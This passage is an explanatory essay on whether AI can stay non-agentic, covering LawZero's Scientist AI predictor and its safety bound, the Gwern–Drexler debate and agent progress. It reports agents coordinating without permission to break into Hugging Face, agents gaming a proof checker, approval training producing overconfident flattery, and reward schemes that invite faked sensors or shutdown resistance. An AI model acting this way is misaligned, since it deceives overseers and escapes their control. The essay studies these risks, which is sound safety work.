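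A system without goals has no reason to be selective in this way, but it also has no reason to warn anybody. Developers could train it to warn people by rewarding warnings that prevent harm, but LawZero's method rules out such rewards. The reward would also be hard to calculate, because if people heed a warning and never release the gas, nobody can observe the damage it would have done. Developers would have to reward warnings that seem convincing, and the system could learn to make frightening predictions that nobody can test.

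LawZero's guardrail withholds an answer if releasing it raises the predicted chance of harm too much. It would let a useful warning through, but it does not address dangers nobody asks about, because it operates only when there is an answer to check. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* assumes that staying silent is the safe option, and defers cases where silence is dangerous to a separate analysis.

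A rule fixed in advance would remove the system's choice about which dangers to report, as Heitzig's rule does for forecasts. For example, the rule could require the system to report every outcome whose expected death toll would rise by more than 1,000 if a product were released. But a person or a system would still have to list the possible outcomes.

### A standing list of possible harms

Ordinary code could keep such a list and check it every night. In LawZero's design, a learned component called the Explainer already proposes statements that may help answer a question, and the predictor judges how likely each statement is. A similar arrangement could look for dangers.

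1. A generator writes down possible outcomes, such as "more people will get skin cancer by 1990".
2. The code asks the predictor how likely each outcome is if the company releases the product, and how likely it is if the company does not.
3. The code prints every outcome for which the difference exceeds a limit that people have set.
4. The staff decide what to investigate.

This gives warnings that nobody asked for, none of them chosen for its effect on the reader. With the evidence available in 1973, a good predictor might have flagged the skin cancer entry before anyone had worked out the chemistry.

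The main practical limit is the time people need to read the results. Checking 10,000 outcomes for each of 1,000 new products means 10 million comparisons. If the predictor wrongly flags one in 1,000, the staff receive 10,000 false alarms, which would take them 200 days to review at 50 a day. They can raise the threshold for flagging and miss some real dangers, or sort the alarms by importance, which again requires ranking them by relevance. The full list is still recorded, so anybody can sort it differently.

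The generator may also miss some dangers. LawZero's Explainer would need changes to do this job, because it looks for statements that help to explain a question somebody has already asked. The staff could combine lists from several generators and add entries of their own. If two generators each missed 10% of dangers independently, both would miss only 1%. But generators trained on the same human writing would tend to miss the same dangers. And the predictor will rate a listed harm as unlikely if the evidence gives no sign of it.

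### An agent that watches for trouble

An agent could collect the missing evidence. In the late 1950s, Lovelock invented a detector sensitive enough to find CFCs in the open air. An agent with such detectors, a laboratory and instructions to look for trouble might have sampled the air every year, noticed that CFCs were building up, and tested how ultraviolet light affects them.

A predictor with ordinary code around it could do some of this, but *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* limits the code's tools to improving the answer to the current question. The code could also suggest experiments for people to carry out, but it would need a way to choose them. Suppose it picks the experiment expected to reduce uncertainty most. Settling a 50–50 question, such as which of two dyes fades faster, provides one bit of information. Settling whether a gas damages the ozone layer, when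 the chance is 1 in 1,000, provides only about 0.011 bits on average. The code would score the dye experiment about 88 times higher. To put the ozone experiment first, its designers would have to specify that some outcomes matter more than others.

An agent that learned its values from rewards would be harder to inspect, and each obvious way of rewarding it has a flaw. If its owners penalise it for every disaster it fails to predict, it gains by warning about everything. If they reward it for each hazard it confirms, it gains by creating more hazards, which it can do in its laboratory. If they score it on its own instruments, it is like the SmartVault's search program, which does as well by deceiving the camera as by protecting the diamond. If they score it on what really happens to people, it has a goal in the outside world and a reason to resist being switched off. A particular agent might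 not act on these incentives. Even a well-meaning agent could do harm with its experiments, since the quickest way to learn what a gas does to the atmosphere may be to release a lot of it.

A standing list of questions, answered with the evidence available in 1973, could have identified the danger of CFCs about a year before Molina and Rowland did. An agent that began sampling the air in the late 1950s might have identified it more than a decade before them, but its owners would have had to trust it with a laboratory and a budget throughout.

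## Chatbots that were turned into agents

A company that won't trust an agent with a laboratory and a budget can sell only predictions and advice. Whether it can stay in business depends on how much more useful agents are than its products. Language models are the best test of this so far, because they began as programs that only predicted text and companies have since turned them into agents. Two writers had made conflicting forecasts of how such competition would go.

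### Gwern's case for agents

In 2016 the pseudonymous essayist Gwern argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that people who use tools will lose to people who use agents, because a tool has to wait for slow and costly humans to approve its suggestions. An agent also becomes more capable than a tool because it can choose what to learn from.

The economic argument starts from Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that speeding up one step of a process helps less and less as the other steps come to take most of the time. Suppose a program takes 50 minutes to write some software and a person takes 10 minutes to check it. If the program becomes ten times as fast, the job takes 15 minutes instead of 60, and the check takes up two-thirds of that time. However fast the program gets, the job can't take less than 10 minutes while a person checks it. As the AI improves, its owner therefore gains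 more by dropping the check.

The person may also make the results worse. In "advanced chess", a human and a chess program play as a team. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves themselves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, the humans mostly picked from moves the program suggested. By about 2007, according to Gwern, teams were increasingly winning because the humans on the other team made mistakes, such as clicking on the wrong square. Gwern saw a similar pattern in American drone warfare, where the air force struggled to hire enough pilots to oversee its drones and the workload was slowly leading pilots to approve decisions without scrutinizing them.

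Chess is a favourable example for this argument because everyone agrees on what counts as winning. People may be able to contribute for much longer where the aim is disputed, as it is in most policy decisions. Gwern also accepted that laws, fear of rare disasters and the danger of many machines failing together could slow or stop the spread of agents, though the pressure to adopt them would remain.

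A learner that chooses its own examples can need far fewer of them. Suppose an engineer wants to know the temperature at which a battery fails, to within a tenth of a degree, and knows only that it lies between 0 and 100 degrees. She will need about a thousand tests if she picks temperatures at random, but only ten if she halves the range with each test. Gwern cites a result for a toy problem in which the number of examples needed to reach an error rate ε falls from roughly 1/ε to roughly log(1/ε) when the learner can choose them.

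Some skills are almost impossible to learn without acting. Recordings of a robot arm moving at random would contain hardly any successful grips, so a program that only studied them would learn little about gripping. A program that controls the arm can repeat its best attempt, vary it and improve. Google DeepMind's Go program, AlphaGo, first learned to predict the moves in human games, which brought it to a professional level. It became superhuman by playing against itself, which exposed it to positions that had never come up in the human games. Gwern also counts choices about computation as actions, such as which parts of a question to focus on and how long to work on them.

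Gwern adds a short proof that the best agent performs at least as well as the best tool. An agent can do whatever a tool does by choosing only to answer. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help. It also covers only performance, and an agent's additional abilities can let it do more harm.

Gwern uses the word "action" broadly. A program that picks the next battery to test takes an action in his sense, but it has no goal beyond finding the temperature, and a few lines of ordinary code could make the same choice. The battery example therefore shows that developers gain by letting a program choose the data, but not that the AI needs goals about the world. AlphaGo is better evidence of such a need, since its developers got the last and largest improvement by rewarding it for winning.

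### Drexler's many services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) expected advanced AI to arrive as a large collection of services, each with a bounded task. In his example, a translation program might know more history, psychology and chemistry than any human translator and still only turn one text into another. He thought making such a program faster and better would keep it on its task, because any computation spent on other plans would be wasted.

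Some of these services would build new services, so AI could improve quickly without any single system rewriting itself. Customers who could order a new service whenever they needed one would gain little from a single agent that does everything. Drexler therefore thought the practical incentives for building general agents were surprisingly weak.

He also responded to the argument that humans are too slow. He agreed that the need for speed would push people to let AI control missile guidance and financial trading directly. But he argued that a government loses little by spending another week on a long-term plan, and that a system able to make an excellent decision can also offer people several excellent options. He noted that American nuclear strategy took decades to plan and revise, although it provides for very fast responses. In AI research, people could set the aims and monitor the results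 from outside the cycle of experiments, so their supervision wouldn't slow each round.

Drexler warned that there was "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents, and that people would probably build general agents unless somebody actively prevented it. He also wanted researchers to study whether services that work together could start to behave like an agent without anyone intending it. Part of his model describes what people ought to build, which events can't refute, but his claim about weak incentives is a forecast that can be checked against the history of language models.

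### From predicting text to taking actions

A language model starts as a program that predicts the next word of a text. Its developers choose the text, and the model can't run experiments or request more. GPT-2, which appeared within months of Drexler's report, and GPT-3, which followed in 2020, acquired a wide range of abilities this way. This was the best evidence yet for tool AI, and it counts against the strongest reading of Gwern's argument about learning.

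Developers then trained the models on human approval, which made them into chatbots that follow instructions. By 2023 hobbyists were wrapping GPT-4 in programs such as Auto-GPT, which prompted the model in a loop to break a goal into steps and carry them out. Tallinn had warned Karnofsky of much the same thing in 2011, saying that anybody could attach a trivial "master" program to a predictor. Companies later built their own scaffolds, gave the models tools such as web browsers and code execution, and used reinforcement learning to reward them for completing tasks.

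Genewein and colleagues list these additions as standard practice today and say that scaling up text prediction alone would not be enough for AGI. They also think developers who run short of good text may be able to train on data that AI systems generate by acting in simulations and in the real world. This is Gwern's argument about learning, now adopted by people at one of the leading companies.

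The general models also changed the economics that Drexler had assumed. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, an essay from 2023, takes his report to suggest a world where developers train a separate model from scratch for each task. ("CAIS" stands for comprehensive AI services, Drexler's name for his model.) That might have made sense when training took little computation, but the essay estimates that a capable model now requires on the order of 10^25 calculations. Separate models for 1,000 tasks would take 10^28. Training one general model, then adapting it to each task with a thousandth as much computation, would take 2 × 10^25 in total, or 500 times less.

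The same saving makes general agents cheap to build. Drexler contrasted his services with a general agent that would require conceptual breakthroughs, so he could reasonably ask why anyone would build one. But once a company has paid for a general model, it can turn the model into an agent by adding code, permissions and some further training, so even modest demand is enough to justify building agents.

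Readers of the essay argued over whether Drexler had still been right that there would be many AIs rather than one unified system. One reader noted that every copy of ChatGPT had the same memories and largely the same values, and that the field had produced three big laboratories with three big models, not the modular economy Drexler had pictured. The essay's author replied that copies of GPT-4 did not plot or coordinate, and that the model was a bounded service, as Drexler had described. Another reader suggested that agents might not get far, because an AI told to make money will try standard strategies that a million other people are also trying, and so will earn an ordinary return. That reader still worried that criminals with AI might improve faster than the systems that detect them.

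### How far the agents have come

The most widely used measure of progress comes from *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which the nonprofit testing organisation METR updates as new models appear. METR estimates how long each of its tasks takes a human expert, then fits a curve that gives an AI agent's chance of success at each task length. The agent's time horizon is the length at which that chance is 50%, so an agent with a two-hour horizon succeeds half the time on tasks that take an expert two hours.

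According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), GPT-4, released in March 2023, had a time horizon of about three and a half minutes, and GPT-5, released in August 2025, had one of 214 minutes. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours, beyond which METR considers measurements with its current tasks unreliable.

These numbers are rough. When METR changed its tasks and testing software in January 2026, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, while its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. A correction in March cut the figures for recent models by up to 20%. Errors of this size are still small compared with a rise from minutes to hours. The larger limitation is that the estimates are based on a 50% success rate, which is too low for most work that nobody checks.

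Companies are using agents more, though unevenly. In a survey by the consulting firm McKinsey, reported in *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), 40% of respondents from organisations with more than $1 billion in annual revenue said they were scaling AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share at smaller organisations stayed at 22%. According to IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*, the survey took place in May and June 2026 and drew 1,719 responses from 97 nations. Among business functions, IT had the highest share of respondents scaling agents, at 12%. The share was 10% in software engineering, which the industry often presents as the showcase for agents, and 3% in manufacturing.

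Financial results have lagged behind adoption. In the same survey, 37% of respondents reported some effect of AI on earnings, and ITPro's *McKinsey says AI is finally paying off for enterprises* notes that this share was unchanged from the year before. The figure covers every kind of AI, so it can't show that agents in particular disappointed their buyers. But it suggests that large companies are adopting agents partly because they expect gains they have yet to see.

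The laboratories report more dramatic results from their own agents. Genewein and colleagues cite an OpenAI report that AI found, confirmed and drafted repairs for nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. They also cite a project in which AI translated a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks. Companies choose which successes to publish, and these projects took a great deal of computing power, so the results show more about what agents can do at their best than about what they usually do. Genewein and colleagues say the automation of AI research has only just begun.

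Progress may also slow. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay on METR's January figures, calculates that horizons have been growing about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. It predicts that the slower rate will return in 2026 or 2027, because companies could expand reinforcement learning quickly only while it used a small share of their computing power. If that is right, the recent pace partly reflects a one-time gain from starting to use reinforcement learning.

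### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a test of how well they could carry out cyberattacks. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another had been exchanging messages, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test would score them.

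Genewein and colleagues doubt that incidents like this are isolated accidents. They say that when the usual approaches fail, groups of agents regularly start to coordinate and look for other ways to reach the goal, sometimes through channels that nobody meant to leave open.

An oracle given the same task could have described how to break into Hugging Face, but a person would have had to carry out the attack. The agents could do it themselves because they had executive power. They didn't need a hidden goal, since an ordinary attempt to do well on the test explains what they did. Taking away their ability to run code would have prevented the attack, but it would also have made the test impossible, because OpenAI was testing what agents with that ability could do.

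The incident also bears on whether copies of a model act as a single system. In 2023 nobody had observed groups of GPT-4 agents coordinating. Three years later hundreds of agents did so without permission, though roughly 500 of the 1,200 did not join the attack. Genewein and colleagues describe another case, in which agents had to prove mathematical conjectures for a simulated conference. One agent found a flaw in the automated proof checker that let it replace a hard problem with a trivial one, and others copied the trick. Several agents then pointed out the cheating, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott. Both groups most resemble what Drexler warned about, services that begin to act together without anyone planning it, rather than one unified agent or a set of separate services.

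### How a predictor picks up goals

Companies gave language models scaffolds and tools on purpose. A model can also pick up implicit agency by imitating people who have goals or by being rewarded for pleasing people.

A program that predicts text has to predict what people with goals will write next. To continue a letter from a buyer bargaining over the price of a house, it has to work out what the buyer wants and what they would say to get it. If somebody uses the program to write the letter, it will produce one that argues for a lower price, although no one rewarded it for getting one. Gwern considered it mostly theoretical that a tool might start to plan like an agent, until GPT-3 showed how well a text predictor could imitate one.

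The mechanism is easier to see with records of games. Suppose developers train a program to predict the moves in a million chess games, each labelled with its result. If a user gives it the start of a new game with the label "White wins", it will predict moves like those in games that White won, so it now plays to win. Gwern mentions the Decision Transformer, a system that deliberately uses this trick.

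A goal that a program acquires by imitation usually lasts only while the text that prompts it is in the input. If the user changes the label to "Black wins", the program plays for the other side. Such goals are easier to control than permanent ones, but anyone can easily prompt them. Developers can't remove them by filtering the training data, because people with goals wrote nearly all of it.

In training on approval, human raters compare a model's answers, and developers adjust the model to produce more of the kind that raters prefer. Suppose a chatbot has a 60% chance of answering a medical question correctly. If it admits that it is unsure, raters approve 70% of the time. If it sounds certain, they approve unless they notice a mistake, and they notice only one mistake in four. They therefore approve of the confident answer 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.75 = 90% of the time, so training makes the chatbot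 sound more certain. Admitting doubt would earn more approval only if raters caught more than three-quarters of the mistakes.

Drexler identified this problem in 2019 in systems that give advice. A system rewarded for the results of its advice gains by misleading clients into following it, much as Yudkowsky's machine gained by showing a patient false odds. Drexler proposed scoring advice on what would happen if the client followed it, which removes the reward for persuasion. The same rule ranked the 100-point plan first in the example of plans that people abandon halfway. But Drexler noted that customers choose between competing systems, and if they prefer flattering advice, companies that sell it will do better. The market may therefore favor models that please people even if their developers never reward them for it.

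Such training may produce only habits. The chatbot in the example doesn't have to plan to sound certain. Drexler stressed that a reward is a signal developers use to adjust a system during training, and that the finished system need not seek rewards. The risk that a system learns a goal grows when developers reward the results of long tasks, because a system that tracks an aim over many steps will then do better than one that follows habits. A goal learned this way becomes part of the model, so a user can't remove it by changing the prompt. One reader of the essay on Drexler's model expected goals to move into the models, partly by accident and partly because companies were already training values into them on purpose.

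Developers can avoid training models on approval and on results, but the models will then be less pleasant to use and worse at long tasks. Imitation is harder to avoid, because models learn most of their abilities from text written by people with goals.

### Which forecast fared better

In *My agents are working. Are yours?*, Jack Clark (2026) credits Drexler with seeing, before ChatGPT, that people would first encounter powerful AI as a set of improving services rather than as a mysterious independent agent. Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, which sells such services. He seems right about that first encounter. For several years, most people who used powerful AI typed a question and read the answer, and many still do.

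Drexler's forecast about incentives has been much less accurate. The leading companies built general agents soon after they had general models to build them from. Gwern correctly predicted the move to agents and both reasons for it. Companies wanted software that finishes jobs without waiting for people, and reinforcement learning made the software better at those jobs. Gwern was less right about timing, since passive prediction took AI much further than the essay suggested it could, and McKinsey's survey still shows little financial gain from agents.

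Drexler still defends the design, arguing in *Framework for a Hypercapable World* that people can direct even superintelligent abilities through structured workflows, without autonomous agents that pursue their own agendas. The history of language models doesn't show that this is impossible. LawZero's plan to put agency in audited code around a predictor is one attempt at it, and calls to slow AI development are partly meant to give such designs time.

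A non-agentic AI could therefore stay non-agentic if its developers kept control of it and accepted some loss of business. Nobody yet knows how much business they would lose, since no company has spent as much on a pure predictor as the leading companies spend on agents. The AI is much less likely to stay non-agentic once other people can use it freely, because a customer needs only a short program to put it in a loop and give it tools.

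## LawZero's Scientist AI, a predictor trained to have no goals

LawZero is trying to build a pure predictor, a kind of system no company has yet spent heavily on. Bengio and his colleagues outlined it in February 2025 in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, which argued that the methods companies use to train general agents could produce systems that people can't control. Their alternative, called Scientist AI, would explain observations instead of acting to imitate or please anyone.

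LawZero opened in Montreal that June. In *Introducing LawZero*, Bengio compared the planned system to a psychologist, who can study a sociopath without behaving like one. The system would have no goals and no memory of earlier questions. People would use its probability estimates to form hypotheses and to check the actions of other companies' agents.

By the following April, Bengio thought he had stressed the absence of agency too much. He told Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, that the world was demanding agents and that LawZero planned to build a safe one from the predictor. The formal safety case that followed in the summer, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, covers only the predictor.

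### Keeping "someone claimed X" apart from "X"

An ordinary language model learns to predict measured facts and cranks' opinions in the same way. LawZero would rewrite the text before training, a step it calls contextualisation. Software would turn every source into one of two kinds of record. A factual observation is a direct measurement, the output of a program that somebody has run, or a proven theorem. Nearly everything else becomes a communication act, which records who said something, where and when. If the Flat Earth Society claims on its website that the Earth is constantly accelerating upwards, the record would be that the society made this claim in 2025, which is true even though the claim is false.

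LawZero wants to stop the predictor from taking on the goals of the people whose writing it learns from, as a text predictor does when it continues a house buyer's letter. A predictor that learns from the rewritten record has to explain why the buyer wrote the letter. A good explanation is that the buyer wanted to pay less, so the predictor treats that goal as a fact about the buyer. The rewriting should also weaken prompt injection, in which an attacker hides a command in a document that an AI will read, because the command would reach the predictor only as something that a source wrote. Bengio and his co-authors expect partial protection, since an attacker might corrupt the rewriting software.

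Most human writing would count as communication acts, so the predictor could become good at predicting what people say while learning little about what is true. The design therefore requires the predictor to estimate how likely X is whenever a source claims X, because X being true is one possible reason for the claim.

Suppose three newspapers report that a drug lowers blood pressure. Before reading them, the predictor gives the drug a 20% chance of working. It assigns an 80% chance to a newspaper printing the report if the drug works and a 30% chance if it doesn't. If the newspapers investigated separately, each report multiplies the odds by 8/3, and the chance that the drug works rises to about 83%. If all three copied one press release, they count as a single report, and the chance rises only to 40%. The dates and sources in the records help the predictor estimate which is more likely.

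*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* sets out what the rewriting must achieve but gives no finished method. Somebody still has to build software that can label a large share of everything people have written. If that software labels a false claim as a measurement, the predictor will learn the claim as fact. Bengio and his co-authors also assume that "X is true" will come to mean what people mean by it, because that meaning best explains claims across many sources and languages. The assumption is plausible for chemistry, where measurements are plentiful, but harder to check for claims about a politician's motives, which nobody can observe directly.

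### What the predictor tries to match

The n rewritten records form a dataset, D_n. The predictor's starting beliefs, P_0, assign probabilities to possible explanations of how the world works, with higher ones for shorter descriptions. If each extra binary digit halves an explanation's probability, an explanation ten digits shorter than another starts out 1,024 times as likely. Combining these beliefs with the dataset gives the posterior, P_n, and developers train a neural network, Q, to match it.

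No computer could calculate P_n exactly. More computing power brings Q closer to P_n, and more data can bring P_n closer to the truth. LawZero calls a predictor honest if it reports its best estimate of P_n without regard to what the answer will cause, so an honest predictor can still be badly wrong.

Developers can't look up P_n to check the network's answers, so they have to penalise answers that conflict with the data or with one another. The Explainer helps them find these conflicts by proposing statements for Q to judge.

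Suppose somebody asks whether a bridge will close this winter, and the Explainer generates the statement that inspectors have found a crack. Q gives the crack a 30% chance. It gives closure a 90% chance if there is a crack and a 10% chance if there isn't. The chance of closure is then 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 34%. If Q had answered 15% without considering the crack, that answer would conflict with its other estimates, and training would penalise it for the inconsistency. When people use the system, it can average its answer over several sets of generated statements and print those statements beside the answer, so that a reader can follow the reasoning.

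A biased choice of statements by the Explainer could push a real network's answers up or down, because the network will not be perfectly consistent. If Q were perfectly consistent, every set of statements would lead to the same 34%.

### Training without regard to consequences

Under LawZero's rule of consequence invariance, developers may not reward, correct or select a predictor because of the effects its answers have. The rule covers the training penalty, the method of adjusting the network and the choice of which version to keep. The predictor can still answer questions about consequences.

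A company could easily break this rule by accident. Suppose it releases two versions of a forecaster and keeps the one whose forecasts come true more often. If one version's forecasts of bank failures frighten depositors into emptying their accounts, those forecasts will look accurate, and the company will keep that version. To avoid this, LawZero's developers would have to compare versions only on the fixed dataset.

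The rule is harder to keep across successive products. LawZero hopes to sell what it builds, so customers will favour some versions, and developers will probably continue with the designs that did well. This process slowly selects for consequences. Bengio and his co-authors consider a single training run, and they separately assume that nobody has engineered the starting beliefs or the data to bring about some outcome.

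They also define the rule mathematically. If every future coin toss is relabelled so that heads becomes tails and tails becomes heads, the past stays the same and each possible future is exactly as likely as its mirror image. A predictor with no preference between heads and tails would answer the relabelled questions just as it answered the originals, whereas one that favoured heads would not. A newly created network will almost certainly fail this test by chance, so the requirement applies to the training process, which must treat a predictor and its mirror image alike. The posterior itself provably passes the test.

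In the earlier example, a number moves up or down by one at each step, and its chance of moving up matches the forecaster's published probability whenever that is between 25% and 75%. A forecaster trying to steer the number to +50 would announce a 75% chance of an upward move at both −10 and +10, because both are below the target. A predictor that passes the mirror test can't do this, because if it announces 75% at −10 it must announce 25% at +10. It can still steer the number towards zero, because those two forecasts push it up from −10 and down from +10.

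Bengio and his co-authors acknowledge that the protection depends on how many equally likely mirror images a harmful event has, and that they don't analyse this for real harms. A coin landing heads has an obvious mirror image in tails, but a company losing the ability to shut down its AI has a much less obvious one. They also say outsiders would find it difficult to test whether a training process meets the requirement.

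The scaffold supplies any agency the system needs, under written rules that auditors can inspect. It also includes the guardrail, which withholds answers that seem too dangerous. If developers train a component to choose the scaffold's tools, they must judge each tool call only by whether it makes the answer more accurate, not by its other effects on the world.

### The safety bound

Training will stop before Q matches P_n exactly, and the remaining errors might be harmful ones. The main theorem in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* limits the probability of this:

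ν_t{Q dangerous} ≤ C_bad · R_shell

- A predictor is dangerous if releasing its answers through the guardrail raises the odds of a particular harmful event by more than a set limit, compared with a system that never answers. The designers choose the event and the limit, and P_n supplies the odds. If the limit is a doubling and the event would otherwise have a 1-in-1,000 chance, a predictor that raises the chance to 5 in 1,000 is dangerous.
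- ν_t{Q dangerous} is the probability that a training run contains a dangerous predictor after t steps. Runs differ because each starts from random numbers and takes the data in random order.
- R_shell describes predictors before training. Sort all the predictors that the random starting numbers could produce into bands, so that those in a band have about the same training penalty. R_shell is the dangerous share in the worst band.
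- C_bad is the largest factor by which training raises the dangerous share within any band.

If, in each band, at most one predictor in a billion is dangerous and training raises that share at most a thousandfold, the probability of getting a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million. This is because the overall probability is an average over the bands, and an average can't exceed the largest value in it.

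The theorem is therefore only as informative as the two numbers, and Bengio and his co-authors say that nobody can compute either directly in practice. They offer reasons to expect both to be small. To cause serious harm, a predictor would have to underestimate danger repeatedly, on just the right questions, while answering well enough elsewhere to keep its penalty low. Few random predictors would do this. Consequence invariance also removes any training signal towards such predictors, so training could favour them only if they shared some feature that it favours for other reasons.

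LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), which announced the safety case, describes the chance of a dangerous system as extremely small under clearly stated conditions. These conditions matter because one of them is that R_shell and C_bad are themselves small.

### Forty errors or one flaw

A toy example shows how much depends on R_shell. Suppose a harmful plan has 40 steps and succeeds only if the predictor wrongly rates every step as safe. The predictor has a 1-in-10 chance of making each error.

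If the 40 errors are independent, the share of dangerous predictors is (1/10)^40, or 10^-40. Training could make dangerous predictors a million times as common, and the share would still be 10^-34. But if one shared flaw causes all 40 errors, and one predictor in ten has that flaw, the share is 1/10. If training could then make dangerous predictors ten times as common, the upper bound on their share would be 1, which rules nothing out.

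Between these extremes, suppose one predictor in a million has a shared flaw and the rest make independent errors. About one predictor in a million is then dangerous, even if the plan takes 400 steps, because the flaw would cause all 400 errors. R_shell therefore depends mainly on the probability of the most likely single flaw, and hardly at all on how many errors the plan requires.

Bengio and his co-authors give a similar illustration, in which a predictor screens a chatbot's replies to 100 users who start out healthy. If seriously harming a user takes 100 mistaken approvals, and each has a 1-in-100 chance, the probability that all 100 users are seriously harmed is 10^-20,000. They say the 1-in-100 figure is illustrative and their theorem does not assume that the mistakes are independent.

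A shared flaw is much more realistic, because a neural network uses the same parameters for every answer. A predictor that had never connected flattery with a user's later breakdown might approve all 10,000 replies. A hidden goal would also cause many errors. The safety case cites *Emergent misalignment*, an experiment in which training language models on a narrow task made them misaligned across many others. Those models had already learned to imitate people, which LawZero's design should prevent, so the result may not carry over. But it suggests that a small change to a network can alter many answers at once.

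Training should remove some shared flaws. LawZero requires a minimum share of training to go to questions about harm, so training would penalise a predictor that approves everything wherever the records link flattery to breakdowns. This defence is strong for common harms but weaker for rare ones, because few records contradict the flaw.

In a more detailed version of the bound, Bengio and his co-authors accept that their estimate could break down if a network can make harmful errors in many different ways without raising its penalty much. Nobody has measured whether it can. The 10^-40 figure illustrates how the argument is supposed to work and is not an estimate of the risk.

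### Goals and knowledge inside the network

A network rewarded only for accuracy might still learn to pursue a different goal. Such an inner goal could arise if planning towards it happened to produce accurate answers during training.

LawZero's main reply is that the bound covers such networks too. Whatever its internal workings, a network can cause the specified harm only by giving a pattern of wrong answers, and Bengio and his co-authors argue that such patterns are rare. Here their argument relies most on the case where wrong answers are independent, but that case fits worst here because an inner goal could produce the whole pattern by itself. They also argue that the predictor keeps no record of earlier questions, so it would struggle to carry out a plan over many conversations. However, the scaffold may supply past questions as context, which would weaken this protection.

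They also have a simpler argument for readers who doubt that C_bad is small. With enough computing power, Q approaches P_n, so the system becomes as safe as one that uses P_n. This argument requires no claim about which predictors training passes through on the way. But it leaves open how much computing power is enough, and it depends on P_n with a guardrail being safe. That assumption could fail if many answers, each with an acceptable amount of risk, together create a serious one.

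P_n could also include a theory in which a malicious agent produced the data. Bengio and his co-authors reply that a predictor can give weight to such a theory without becoming the agent, much as a detective can suspect a murderer. Asking the predictor for its explanations should reveal the theory, and giving the theory weight would raise the estimates of harm and make the system more cautious. This reply works if Q reports the theory accurately. If Q omits it, Q no longer matches P_n, and the argument again depends on the bound.

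LawZero has only a partial solution to the problem of latent knowledge, but argues that it doesn't need a full one. On its account, a hidden planner would have to appear in the Explainer's statements or cause a run of false answers about harm, and the bound is supposed to make such runs unlikely. Three of LawZero's replies therefore depend on R_shell being small.

### Could it compete?

LawZero argues that the design need not make the system less capable. The rewritten data still contains the original words, so people could in principle recover a language model's predictions by asking how likely a given word is to come next. Bengio and his co-authors call this an engineering requirement that they have not tested. Bengio told Wiblin that a predictor trained to find causes might reason better than current models in unfamiliar situations. Wiblin doubted this because AI companies would presumably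 be pursuing the approach if it were better. Bengio answered that he had not yet published the mathematics and that the companies were too busy competing to try a different approach.

A reader of the interview raised a different problem. If one army's soldiers aim on an AI's advice and the other army's AI fires the gun itself, the second army has an advantage even if both AIs have the same information. Likewise, a company with superhuman staff would have an advantage over a rival that only gets superhuman business advice. Better predictions don't remove the disadvantage of waiting for people to act.

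Bengio proposes turning the predictor into an agent. The scaffold would use the predictor to estimate how likely each possible action is to achieve the user's goal safely, then carry out a suitable one. He told Wiblin that the mathematics behind the predictor's safety could give such an agent the same kind of guarantee if developers modified the training. The safety case published three months later leaves agents to future work.

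Searching for the best action makes the predictor's mistakes more dangerous. Suppose the scaffold compares 10,000 actions, and one in every thousand is a harmful action that the predictor wrongly gives a near-perfect score. If only five good actions score as high as those ten harmful ones, a scaffold that picks at random from the top 15 will choose a harmful action two times out of three. A user who asks about a single random action would get such an error only about once in a thousand questions. The search program in the SmartVault example had the same effect, because it looked for whatever scored well, including ways to fool the camera. A guarantee for the predictor therefore doesn't automatically extend to an agent that searches through its answers.

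### What the guarantee leaves out

The safety case covers only hidden goals in the predictor. Its theorem concerns harms that need many coordinated errors, so it would not cover a single unintended error, such as a wrong drug dose, that could kill a patient.

It also leaves out misuse. Bengio told Wiblin that he now thinks people are probably more likely to use AI to build a worldwide dictatorship than to lose control of it by accident, partly because he believes he has found a way to prevent the latter. He added that somebody could remove the guardrail or tell the AI to fend for itself. He therefore wants countries to agree to develop advanced AI safely, share its benefits and not use it to dominate one another. His comparison of the two risks relies on Scientist AI working and on developers adopting it, neither of which has happened yet.

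The theorem applies to one predictor at a time. Suppose 20 news services each use their own predictor, and each predictor estimates that publishing a gloomy forecast about a bank would lead 1% of depositors to withdraw their money. Each service might reasonably publish, but together the forecasts could lead up to 20% of depositors to withdraw, and the bank might fail. Bengio and his co-authors leave such interactions, and attacks by people who tamper with the data, to later research. The theorem also can't cover harms that the data gives no sign of, because which predictors count as dangerous depends on odds taken from P_n.

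### The planned experiments

Experiments could disprove the bound much more easily than confirm it. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio and his co-authors propose training many predictors from different random starting points, grouping them by training penalty, and searching each group for dangerous ones. Finding many dangerous predictors in one group would refute the claim that R_shell is small.

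Finding no dangerous predictors would prove much less. If LawZero trained 3,000 predictors and its attackers found none dangerous, it could be about 95% confident that fewer than 1 in 1,000 such predictors are dangerous. That would be useful to know, but it is very far from 10^-34. R_shell is also defined for untrained networks, and a network with random parameters almost never answers accurately, so nobody could find enough accurate ones by chance to estimate what share of them are dangerous. The safety case suggests exploring these rare networks with methods from statistical physics, including training with added noise.

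Researchers could test C_bad with a harmless trait that stands in for danger. They would check whether signals used in training, such as how strongly the penalty pushes the network to change, predict which of several equally accurate predictors have that trait. If the signals do, training might also favour dangerous predictors.

Researchers could also test how a predictor handles meaning by asking it about "X" and "someone claimed X", then translating or rewording both questions to see whether its answers change. Another test would use topics where its training data contained almost nothing but claims. These tests don't require an estimate of R_shell, and a failure would be informative even in a small model.

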